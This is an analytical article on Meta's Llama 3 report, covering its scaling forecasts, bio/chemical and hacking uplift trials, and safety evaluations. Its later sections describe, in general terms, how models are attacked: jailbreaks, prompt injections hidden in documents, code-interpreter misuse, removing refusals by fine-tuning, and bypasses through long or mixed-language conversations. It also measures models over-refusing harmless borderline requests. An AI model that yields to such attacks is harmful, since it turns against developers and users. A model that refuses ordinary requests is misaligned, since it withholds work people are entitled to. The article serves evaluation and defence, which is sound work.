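# Meta's "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" report and its safety findings

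## What is Llama 3, and how did Meta predict its performance before training it?

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in 2024. Meta's Llama Team described it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a technical report dated 23 July 2024. The models come in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Meta had released earlier 8B and 70B versions in April. The July models are officially named Llama 3.1, but the report calls them Llama 3.

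Meta built the models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a short piece of text, averaging just under four characters of English with Llama 3's vocabulary. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, Meta tuned the base model on sample instructions and human feedback, and taught it to refuse harmful requests. Meta released the base and instruction-tuned versions of every size, together with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier that flags unsafe prompts and answers.

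Llama 3's weights (its trained parameters) are open, so anyone who accepts the licence can download, run and modify them. Meta did not release the training data, and the licence excludes companies with more than 700 million active users. Meta justifies releasing the weights partly by citing its safety tests.

Meta trained the flagship model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), almost 50 times that of the largest model in the previous generation, Llama 2. Meta judged it to be on a par with GPT-4 across a variety of tasks. Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*, a commentary published on release day, placed it in the range of Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models now far outperform it, but researchers in 2026 still use its tokenizer and the 8B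 model from the same family in experiments.

### Choosing the size of the model

A training run on up to 16,000 GPUs is too expensive to repeat, so Meta had to choose the flagship model's size before starting. It used scaling laws, which are trends fitted to small training runs and extended to large ones.

A given amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best balance, Meta trained models of several sizes at each of a series of compute budgets between 6×10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. Across all budgets, the models ranged from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta measured each model's loss (the average error in predicting the next token) on text held out from training. At a fixed budget, loss plotted against the number of training tokens forms a U shape, and Meta fitted a parabola to each one. The bottom of the parabola marks the compute-optimal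 model, the one with the lowest loss for that amount of compute.

Meta then assumed that the optimal number of training tokens, $N^{\star}$, grows with the compute budget $C$ as a power law:

$$N^{\star}(C) = A\,C^{\alpha}$$

The report gives α = 0.53 and A = 0.29, and states that extending this law to 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP suggests a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. However, the printed constants give about 10.5 trillion tokens, more than a third below the stated figure. The base-10 logarithm of 3.8×10²⁵ is 25.58. Multiplying that by 0.53 and adding the logarithm of 0.29, which is −0.54, gives 13.02, the logarithm of about 10.5 trillion.

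The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens turns each token count into a model size:

| α | A | Optimal tokens | Implied parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 (lowest value that rounds to 0.53) | 0.285 | 7.7 trillion | 827 billion |
| 0.53 (as printed) | 0.29 | 10.5 trillion | 605 billion |
| 0.535 (upper limit of rounding) | 0.295 | 14.3 trillion | 443 billion |
| 0.5378 (needed for the stated result) | 0.29 | 16.6 trillion | 382 billion |

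Rounding therefore explains much of the gap but not all of it, because an exponent of 0.538 would round to 0.54. Perhaps Meta cut off the extra digits instead of rounding them, which would reconcile the numbers. The November 2024 revision of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* repeats both the constants and the 16.55 trillion figure. The extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponent. At this compute budget, adding 0.01 to it multiplies the recommended number of tokens by 1.8, and the constants as printed would have led to a model about 50% larger than the one Meta built.

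405 billion parameters is still a reasonable choice. Meta observed that the parabolas flatten around their lowest point as the compute budget grows, so a moderate departure from the optimum reduces performance only slightly. The final figures are also consistent, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.79×10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the reported compute.

### From compute to a test score

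Loss on general text does not directly measure how many exam questions a model will get right, so Meta forecast this using an intermediate quantity, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. If a model assigns probability p to the text of the correct answer, the negative log-likelihood is −ln p, which Meta normalizes for the length of the answer. Before normalization, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, 0.1 gives 2.3 and 0.5 gives 0.69, so lower is better. The advantage over accuracy is that this number can improve even while the model still gets the question wrong because it assigns a higher probability to a wrong option.

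Meta then made the forecast using two fits. The first was a straight line relating the negative log-likelihood of a benchmark's correct answers to the logarithm of training compute. Meta fitted this line using only the small compute-optimal models, none above 10²² FLOP, then extended it to 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to predict the flagship's negative log-likelihood.

The other fit converts that value into accuracy with an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), which can be written as

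$$\text{Accuracy}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

where L is the negative log-likelihood, b is roughly the score from guessing, a + b is the ceiling, and k and L₀ set how steep the curve is and where its steepest point lies. The shape reflects how multiple-choice tests work. Weak models guess, so their scores sit at chance level, and strong models run out of questions to get right. Small models say little about the upper part of such a curve, so Meta added data from the Llama 2 models, even though these had trained on a different mix of data and with a different tokenizer.

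The method applies only to compute-optimal models. Meta trained the 8B and 70B models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model takes less compute to run. A forecast from compute alone would be unreliable for these two models.

### How good was the forecast?

Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it only slightly underestimated the flagship's final performance. The evidence is one chart for ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark of grade-school science questions. The text does not give the error in percentage points. Meta published the forecast together with the outcome, and only for this benchmark, so readers cannot tell whether the ARC Challenge forecast was typical or unusually accurate.

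Meta also describes the extrapolation as spanning four orders of magnitude, though going from 10²² to 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP is a factor of 3,800, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude. Only the straight line had to extrapolate across all of this large range. The S-curve also drew on data from Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about one fiftieth of the flagship's compute. The choice of benchmark probably helped too, because a 405-billion-parameter model answering school science questions should land high on the S-curve, where the curve is nearly flat and an error in the predicted likelihood barely changes the predicted score.

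Other researchers have since tried similar forecasts on more benchmarks. The closest to a replication is *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, by Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024). They trained 16 small models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the performance of two larger ones, of 7 and 13 billion. Training the small models took 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. The researchers used Meta's S-curve but treated model size and number of training tokens as separate inputs when predicting the likelihood, so that the method would also cover models trained past the compute-optimal point. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points for both larger models on four of eight benchmarks, including the widely used knowledge test MMLU. The average error over all eight was about 4 points.

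ARC Challenge was their worst case. For both target models, the forecast was about 17% below the true score in relative terms. Meta's forecast was also too low, but by much less, and it extrapolated further. The targets here used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small model. Part of the error came from the choice of inputs. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted the likelihood from compute alone, as Meta had, the error in that step fell from 7.0% to 2.4% for the 7B model on ARC Challenge, but rose from 1.3% to 4.3% on MMLU. They also found that noisy benchmarks were harder to predict. The more a small model's likelihoods varied between its last few checkpoints, the worse the accuracy forecast for the large model tended to be (a correlation of 0.82).

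*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18, or 39%, showed performance improving smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to use. Small changes in set-up also affected the trends. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave an erratic trend in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's.

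The 39% is not a failure rate for Meta's method, because Lourie and colleagues looked at loss on general text and counted S-shaped improvement as hard to extrapolate. Meta used the likelihood of the benchmark's own answers and fitted an S-shaped curve. Their result does undermine generalizing from one good chart to other benchmarks. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same point about the two-step method, whose fitted constants it describes as specific to one model and one benchmark. Meta's use of Llama 2 data is another weakness. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, reports that loss corresponds to ability across changes of size, architecture and even tokenizer only if the pre-training data stay the same, and Meta's S-curve included models trained on different data.

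### Is the intermediate step needed?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that it does more harm than good. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6×10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of larger ones. The direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for a two-stage forecast with an S-curve. The two-stage forecast often fit the small models better but predicted the large ones less accurately. The researchers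 attribute this to the S-curve amplifying errors in the likelihood forecast.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with their average error rising above 30 points when they skipped the intermediate step. The two results are less contradictory than they look. The Apple team held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed when comparing the methods, and used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the flat stretch where a direct fit has no trend to follow. Their largest target also had only 6.7 times the compute of the runs used for the fit, while Meta's had 3,800 times. Nobody has shown that the direct formula stays accurate over that large a gap, so the Apple result is a good reason to prefer it for short extrapolations but weak evidence about Meta's long one.

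Loss extrapolates well from small training runs to large ones. Marin, a team that publishes its training runs openly, registered a forecast of its largest Delphi model's final loss before the result was known. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2%, based on runs that used 300 times less compute. Predicting benchmark accuracy from loss is harder, and the same Delphi models show how inaccurate those predictions can be.

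van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried to predict Delphi's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a worked-out answer. The largest model, at 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9% of them. Every model below 10²² FLOP solved 2% or fewer. A two-stage forecast fitted to the small models alone came out as a flat line near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, since an S-curve fitted to a row of near-zero scores has no way of locating the rise. Adding stronger models from outside the family repaired the S-curve, which is the job Llama 2 did for Meta. But the target sat close to the steepest part of the curve, and there even a small error in the predicted likelihood threw the accuracy off. ARC Challenge probably spared Meta this problem.

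Their remedy is to make the test easier by degrees. They show a small model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and record how accuracy rises with the amount of help, H. Leaving aside a floor and a ceiling, they fit one curve to everything:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where σ is the standard S-curve and C is now the logarithm of compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test. From models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, this predicted the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points, where an ordinary fit to the same models missed by 13. The stronger model giving the help was Llama 3's 8B version, with the solution in front of it. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

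This is the best evidence so far that long-range forecasts of accuracy can work even where small models fail almost completely. But the benchmark must include a worked solution for every problem, and the Delphi forecasts depended on averaging over repeated training runs. With one run per budget, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

### Why this does not forecast dangerous abilities

van Adrichem and colleagues name safety as one use for better forecasts: a developer could anticipate the scale at which models acquire a dangerous ability. Meta's method is poorly suited to that. It needs a fixed set of questions with known correct answers, because the quantity it extrapolates is the probability of those answers. A workable plan for an attack has no single correct wording to track. Small models would also fail at such a task outright, which brings back the flat line at zero. Hinting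 might help here, but its inventors have not yet tried it on safety tests.

ARC Challenge accuracy is also an average over many questions, so it can rise smoothly while results on single questions jump or even fall. Krajewski and colleagues point out that OpenAI saw this when it forecast GPT-4's scores on programming problems. The average is what counts on an exam, but for misuse, one task that a model suddenly becomes able to do may matter more than many tasks it was already getting better at.

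The forecast also covers models only up to the end of pre-training. Post-training, tools and skilled prompting change what a model can do, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* instead estimates the upper range of scores that models reach after current post-training for a given amount of pre-training compute. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, and tests its estimates on later generations of models.

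How much a model adds to someone's ability to do harm depends on what that person already knows and can find by other means, so even a perfect forecast of the model's score would not be enough to predict it. Meta waited until it had a model to test and gave it to people, rather than trying to extrapolate this effect from small models.

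## Did Llama 3 help people plan biological, chemical or cyber attacks?

Meta ran two trials with human participants, one on planning biological and chemical attacks and one on hacking. Both measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. Meta found no statistically significant uplift in either trial, but it left out the numbers needed to judge the first, and the second could detect only large effects.

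### The biological and chemical trial

Participants worked in teams of two and had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack, covering the main stages from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams could also use Llama 3, connected to web search, code-running tools and a collection of hundreds of scientific papers.

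Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored every stage of each plan for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their scores after seeing the group's, to reduce individual bias. Meta pooled the results into one score per plan.

Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than control teams. This was also true for each model (70B and 405B) and each type of scenario (biological and chemical). Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of contributing to such attacks. *Public Safety*, from the US government agency NTIA, likewise held at the time that no existing model, open or closed, helped with these tasks more than information on the internet did.

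Meta does not give the number of teams, their average scores, the size of the difference or a confidence interval. It also does not say whether the teams used a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Meta's other release documents do not give these details either. The launch post, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), adds that outside experts assisted and that Meta had "not detected a meaningful uplift". The model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, mentions the testing but gives no result. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tabulates public uplift studies, lists this trial's sample size as "Not provided" and its effect as "No data".

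Meta says it ran a preliminary study and a power analysis to make sure the sample was large enough. But a power analysis starts from the smallest effect that researchers want to detect, and Meta does not say how large that effect was.

### Why "no significant uplift" is not "no uplift"

A small trial can easily miss a real effect, because differences in skill and luck between teams drown it out. The power of a trial is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. With n teams in each of two groups, the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

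$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where d is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between teams. Since Meta gives no sample size, the numbers of teams in this table are purely illustrative. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Teams per group | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) | Share of control teams that the average team with the model would beat |
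|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 89% |
| 25 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 65% |

If the model really did lift the average team above 71% of control teams, a trial with 10 teams per group would miss that effect about three times in four. Looking at subgroups does not help, because each one contains fewer teams.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should aim for 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations would then take about 83 teams per group instead of 50. They also recommend equivalence tests for results that are not significant. In these tests, researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be tolerable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Meta reports no such test, so its result shows only that it detected no effect.

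### The hacking trial

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's companion paper on security, describes the other trial in much more detail. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half "novices" with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack with only the internet for help, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the 405B model available in a chat window. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack people completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

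Novices completed 22% more phases with the model than without it, and saved about 9 minutes per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than 2 minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, because results varied widely between people. No novice finished every phase of a challenge, with or without the model. Novices said that the model reduced their mental effort, but experts' comments were mixed.

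The 22% is hard to interpret because everyone used the model second. Participants may have done better in the second hour because of what they had learned in the first, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. Letting half of them start with the model would have balanced out this practice effect. Wan and colleagues list this problem and two others that could have hidden a benefit. Some sessions overran into participants' meetings, which put them under time pressure, and some participants let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have the full output.

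They also acknowledge that "only large effect sizes can be detected". Even without the confounds, comparing 31 novices with their own earlier performance gives an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if it is at least about half the standard deviation of the individual changes. The result is compatible with either a useful benefit for novices or none. It is better evidence about experts, whose completion rate did not rise, though the same confounds apply.

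### Automated tests of attack skills

Meta also ran three kinds of offensive test without human attackers. (Wan and colleagues separately tested risks to applications built on the models, such as prompt injection and the abuse of code interpreters.)

In the phishing test, Llama 3 tried to persuade a simulated victim to compromise their own security, for example by opening a malicious attachment. Another language model played the victim, and a judge model scored 250 conversations per attacker. Four people also rated a small sample on a five-point scale, giving the 405B model 2.62, GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 and the open model Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The judge's scores correlated closely with the human ones (0.89), but the success rates are less convincing. The judge rated 24% of the 70B model's attempts successful, compared with only 14% for the larger 405B model. Llama 3 70B was both the judge and the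 victim, which may have favoured the smaller attacker. Simulated victims may also react differently from real people.

In the autonomous test, the models controlled one computer and had to break into another with known vulnerabilities, following the phases of a ransomware attack. They were good at finding open ports and network services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Meta's main technical report gives 20 runs for the 70B model and 23 for the 405B, whereas Meta's other paper, by Wan and colleagues, gives 85. The larger figure may include other companies' models, which appear in Wan and colleagues' comparison chart, but neither paper explains the difference.

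On small programs with planted vulnerabilities, the 405B model outperformed the other models tested, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 22%. Wan and colleagues did not consider this a breakthrough, because the programs were very small and the team had no evidence that AI outperformed conventional tools on real software.

In its launch post, Meta says none of its offensive cyber tests showed meaningful uplift. But only the trial with employees compared people with and without the model, so the other tests measured what Llama 3 could do alone or in simulation, not how much it would help an attacker.

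### Which version of the model should Meta have tested?

The most serious objection to Meta's testing came within days of the release. *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that Meta had apparently tested only the version trained to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals through further training, so the version without refusals is the one that matters for misuse. Refusals would also bias an uplift trial towards finding no effect, because a team whose model refuses has to fall back on web search, like a control team.

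The charge is wrong about the phishing test, for which Wan and colleagues used helpful-only models so that refusals would not mask ability. It is still unresolved for the biological and chemical trial. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, also could not tell which version Meta had used there. They quoted only the launch post and overlooked the fuller account of the trial's design in the main report, but that account does not specify the version either. Meta clearly had helpful-only models available in July 2024, and if it used one in the trial, it could have said so in a sentence.

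It is also unclear whether the model in the hacking trial could still refuse requests. Wan and colleagues describe the trial's results as "without guardrail mitigations", but elsewhere they use "guardrails" for separate filters such as Llama Guard 3, and removing those filters leaves the model's own refusals in place. Bowen and colleagues point out that models still refused requests in another of the paper's supposedly unguarded tests.

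Besides turning off refusals, testers need good elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Critics in 2024 rated Meta's elicitation as very poor, which is fair for the autonomous hacking test. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try chain-of-thought prompting, a common technique in which the model reasons step by step. They also acknowledge that attackers might do better by fine-tuning the model or building better software around it. They tested vulnerability finding with single prompts, although Google's Naptime project had already shown that tools and repeated steps improve such results. The biological and chemical trial made better use of tools, but Meta mentions no extra training on relevant tasks.

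The criticism is that Meta's tests might have missed a dangerous model, not that Llama 3 was one. Some critics assumed that Llama 3 wasn't dangerous, and they are probably right. The models failed at exploitation in every autonomous run, so somewhat better prompting seems unlikely to have produced a capable attacker.

### What later trials found

Some later trials have shown clear uplift, mostly with stronger models and on written or computer-based tasks. The table shows biological trials collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. The ratio is the average score with the model divided by the score without it, so 1 means no uplift.

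| Trial | Participants | Task | Ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Planning an attack | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI | 100 people | Research tasks for creating a threat | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | Planning acquisition of a weapon | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (later trial) | Not given | Same | 1.5 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | Same | 1.7 | No |
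| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Same | 2.5 | Yes |

Sonnet 3.7 doubled scores in one trial and had no significant effect in another. Sonnet 4 users scored 70% higher than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Meta did not report an effect size, so readers can't tell whether its null result was closer to Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.7 or RAND's 0.94.

Like Meta, Anthropic ran trials in which people wrote plans and experts graded them. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days and used Claude with its safeguards removed. Those with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. So a planning trial can detect uplift when the model is capable and does not refuse. Meta's trial used an older model, which may have refused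 some requests, and gave people much less time. Any of these could explain the different result.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with access to several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts also answered without AI, the novices with models scored higher than the experts. The study had only 57 participants, and some found a few of the questions online. The models often scored better on their own than the novices using them, so an uplift trial can understate how much a model would help a skilled user.

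AI has helped much less with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to work with AI or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, without protocols or human guidance, they attempted tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers off. In that group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

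The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes considerable uplift, and some results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

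This null result is far more useful than Meta's because it comes with a published interval, which rules out very large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Hong and colleagues' data rule out a fivefold effect on completing the core tasks, at least for novices using mid-2025 models in this way.

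There is less evidence on hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that an AI agent connected to hacking tools made it easier for a novice to start entering security competitions and showed signs of speeding up the novice's progress. Meta's participants had only a chat window, so their results are weak evidence about working with such an agent.

For biology, the laboratory trial supports Meta's low-risk judgement better than Meta's own data do. If much stronger models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the work, Llama 3 probably would not have either. The trial did not study trained scientists or chemical weapons, so this inference does not extend to them. People may also learn to use models more effectively than the participants did. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that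 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, though photographs might have helped with troubleshooting.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, during which developers released several new models. The same co-author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests in between. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. Meta cannot do this for copies of Llama 3 that people have already downloaded.

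## How did Meta test for harmful answers, and how well does Llama Guard 3 block them?

Most of Meta's safety work dealt with more everyday problems than weapons or hacking, namely models answering requests they should refuse and refusing requests they should answer. Meta measured these with the violation rate, which is the share of test prompts to which the model gives an answer that breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless borderline prompts that the model refuses.

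Neither the violation rate nor the false refusal rate means much alone. For example, a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. Making a model more cautious usually lowers violations and raises false refusals, because many harmless requests resemble harmful ones. One of Meta's borderline prompts asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend, which a model might refuse because of the word "steal".

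Meta built its own benchmarks, partly because public ones did not cover newer abilities such as tool use. Each capability or language had more than 4,000 prompts, including single questions and longer conversations. People wrote borderline prompts and adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts ranged from plainly harmful requests to sophisticated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

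### Teaching the model what to refuse

Safety fine-tuning used the same two kinds of prompt. Adversarial examples paired a harmful request with a safe response, and borderline examples paired a harmless but similar-looking request with a helpful response. Meta first mixed these with ordinary helpfulness data in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate sample answers. It then used direct preference optimization (DPO), where the model trains on a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. DPO worked particularly well when the two answers were very different.

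Meta found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Its data vendors made mistakes, especially on subtle points of policy, so Meta built AI-assisted tools to check their work.

The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data in its training mix than the 70B to reach comparable safety. Larger models were also better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so they could refuse more of the adversarial prompts and fewer of the borderline ones. Meta's comparisons with competitors focus on the 405B model, and the 8B, which is the easiest to run, is probably less safe than those results suggest.

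Safety learned in English transferred poorly to other languages. Training in one language improved safety in some others, but Meta still had to collect safety data for each language it supported. Meta warns that Llama 3 may produce harmful content, particularly in languages other than English.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

Meta compared the 405B model with two closed systems accessed over the internet and one open model it ran itself. Without a filter, the 405B gave harmful answers much less often than the open model but refused more harmless requests. With Llama Guard 3 added, it was at least as safe as both closed systems in every supported language, and its rate of refusing harmless requests was competitive. On long documents and very long prompts, it gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than one competitor, and it was safer than another but refused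 more harmless requests.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges in a footnote that outsiders cannot reproduce these numbers because the benchmarks are internal, so Meta did not name the competitors. The comparison may also favour Llama 3, since Meta trained it to follow the policy behind the benchmarks, while its competitors presumably followed their own. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's model card for the filter, says that a safety classifier should likewise do better on a test that matches its own policy.

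Benchmarks cover only the problems someone thought to include, so Meta also used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. The team included experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and content from particular countries. Child-safety experts held separate sessions. Long conversations led to more harmful answers than single questions, and a model that had started giving harmful answers often kept giving them. Mixing languages also produced more violations. Prompts in less common languages could get around the safety training too, though the answers were often too poor to help an attacker much. Tool use created more vulnerabilities, many of them in early versions of the models.

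Meta used these findings to improve its training data and benchmarks. The report gives no success rates for the red team's attacks, so readers cannot tell how many still worked on the released models.

### Risks to applications built on Llama 3

Some attacks target the applications developers build on a model. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to follow instructions that conflict with the developer's, for example by hiding them in a document the model reads. Meta's injections succeeded against the 405B model 21.7% of the time. On average, Llama 3 was more susceptible than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro but less susceptible than the Mixtral models.

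Meta also tested how often its models complied with requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs the code a model writes. The 405B model complied with 10.4% of these requests and the 70B model with 3.8%. However, Wan and colleagues put the 405B model's rate at 1%, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 0.8%, and neither paper explains why the two 405B figures differ. Adding Llama Guard 3 reduced compliance with these requests to zero. Wan and colleagues still expected real attackers to find ways around it, and advised developers to run model-written code in a secure, isolated environment.

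Meta released two other filters for developers:

- **Prompt Guard** is a small classifier, with 86 million parameters, that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a source not used in its training, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. It caught only 71.4% of injections hidden in third-party content, which Wan and colleagues consider the most serious kind for users of applications.
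- **Code Shield** scans the code a model writes for known insecure patterns, without running it. The need is real, because the 405B model suggested insecure code in 31% of Meta's code-completion tests. When Meta checked samples by hand, 96% of the code that the underlying detector flagged was insecure, and it caught 79% of the insecure code.

### How Llama Guard 3 works

Llama Guard 3 is a version of the 8B model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text. It can check the user's prompt before the main model sees it, the main model's answer before the user sees it, or both. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories of harm involved. The probability it assigns to the first token serves as a score, so a developer can set how strict the filter is.

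Llama Guard 3 covers 13 hazard categories from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium. They include violent crimes, hate, privacy, elections and indiscriminate weapons. Meta added a fourteenth category for code-interpreter abuse. Developers can switch categories on or off, and the filter supports eight languages.

Meta tested Llama Guard 3 on the 405B model's answers. All the figures below are changes relative to the model without a filter.

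| Language | Violations, filtering answers only | False refusals, filtering answers only | Violations, filtering both | False refusals, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| Portuguese | −57% | +13% | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −50% | +10% | −60% | +27% |
| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
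| Thai | −39% | +8% | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |

Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 reduces violations by 65% on average, which matches the mean across the eight languages when it filters both prompts and answers. Violations fell most in English, but false refusals in English doubled. The importance of that increase depends on the starting rate, which Meta does not state in the text. A rise from 2% to 4% would be tolerable for many applications, but a rise from 15% to 30% would not.

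Filtering only the answers looks like the better choice for most developers. In English, it removes 75% of violations and raises false refusals by 25%. Adding the prompt filter removes another 11 percentage points of the original violations but quadruples the rise in false refusals, because it blocks prompts that sound dangerous even when the model would have answered them safely. Meta found a similar pattern on harmless prompts about cybersecurity, where the false refusal rate was 2% when filtering only answers and 10% when filtering both.

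### Why weapons show a 0% change

Meta also breaks down the English results by category. With both filters on, violations fell by 100% for elections, 91% for hate and 59% for child sexual exploitation. For indiscriminate weapons, which include biological and chemical ones, the change was 0%.

That looks like a complete failure, but it is a result of how Meta calculated the change:

$$\text{Relative change} = \frac{V_{\text{with filter}} - V_{\text{without filter}}}{V_{\text{without filter}}}$$

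Here V is the violation rate. If the model gives almost no violating answers on weapons even without a filter, there is little for the filter to reduce. According to a footnote, the rates were too low for this evaluation to measure, but not necessarily zero. The test therefore does not measure how well Llama Guard 3 would block dangerous weapons content.

The figures for the other categories may also be based on very few violations. Depending on what the filter checked, it reduced hate violations by 36%, 82% or 91%, which matches 4, 9 or 10 out of 11. It reduced privacy violations by 40% or 60%, which matches 2 or 3 out of 5. Meta does not publish the counts, and larger ones could produce the same percentages. But if there were only five privacy violations, a single answer would change the result by 20 percentage points.

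### Why most flagged answers may be harmless

On Meta's English test of answers, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of the harmful answers (its recall) and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Harmful answers are rare in most applications, so many of the answers it flags there could be harmless.

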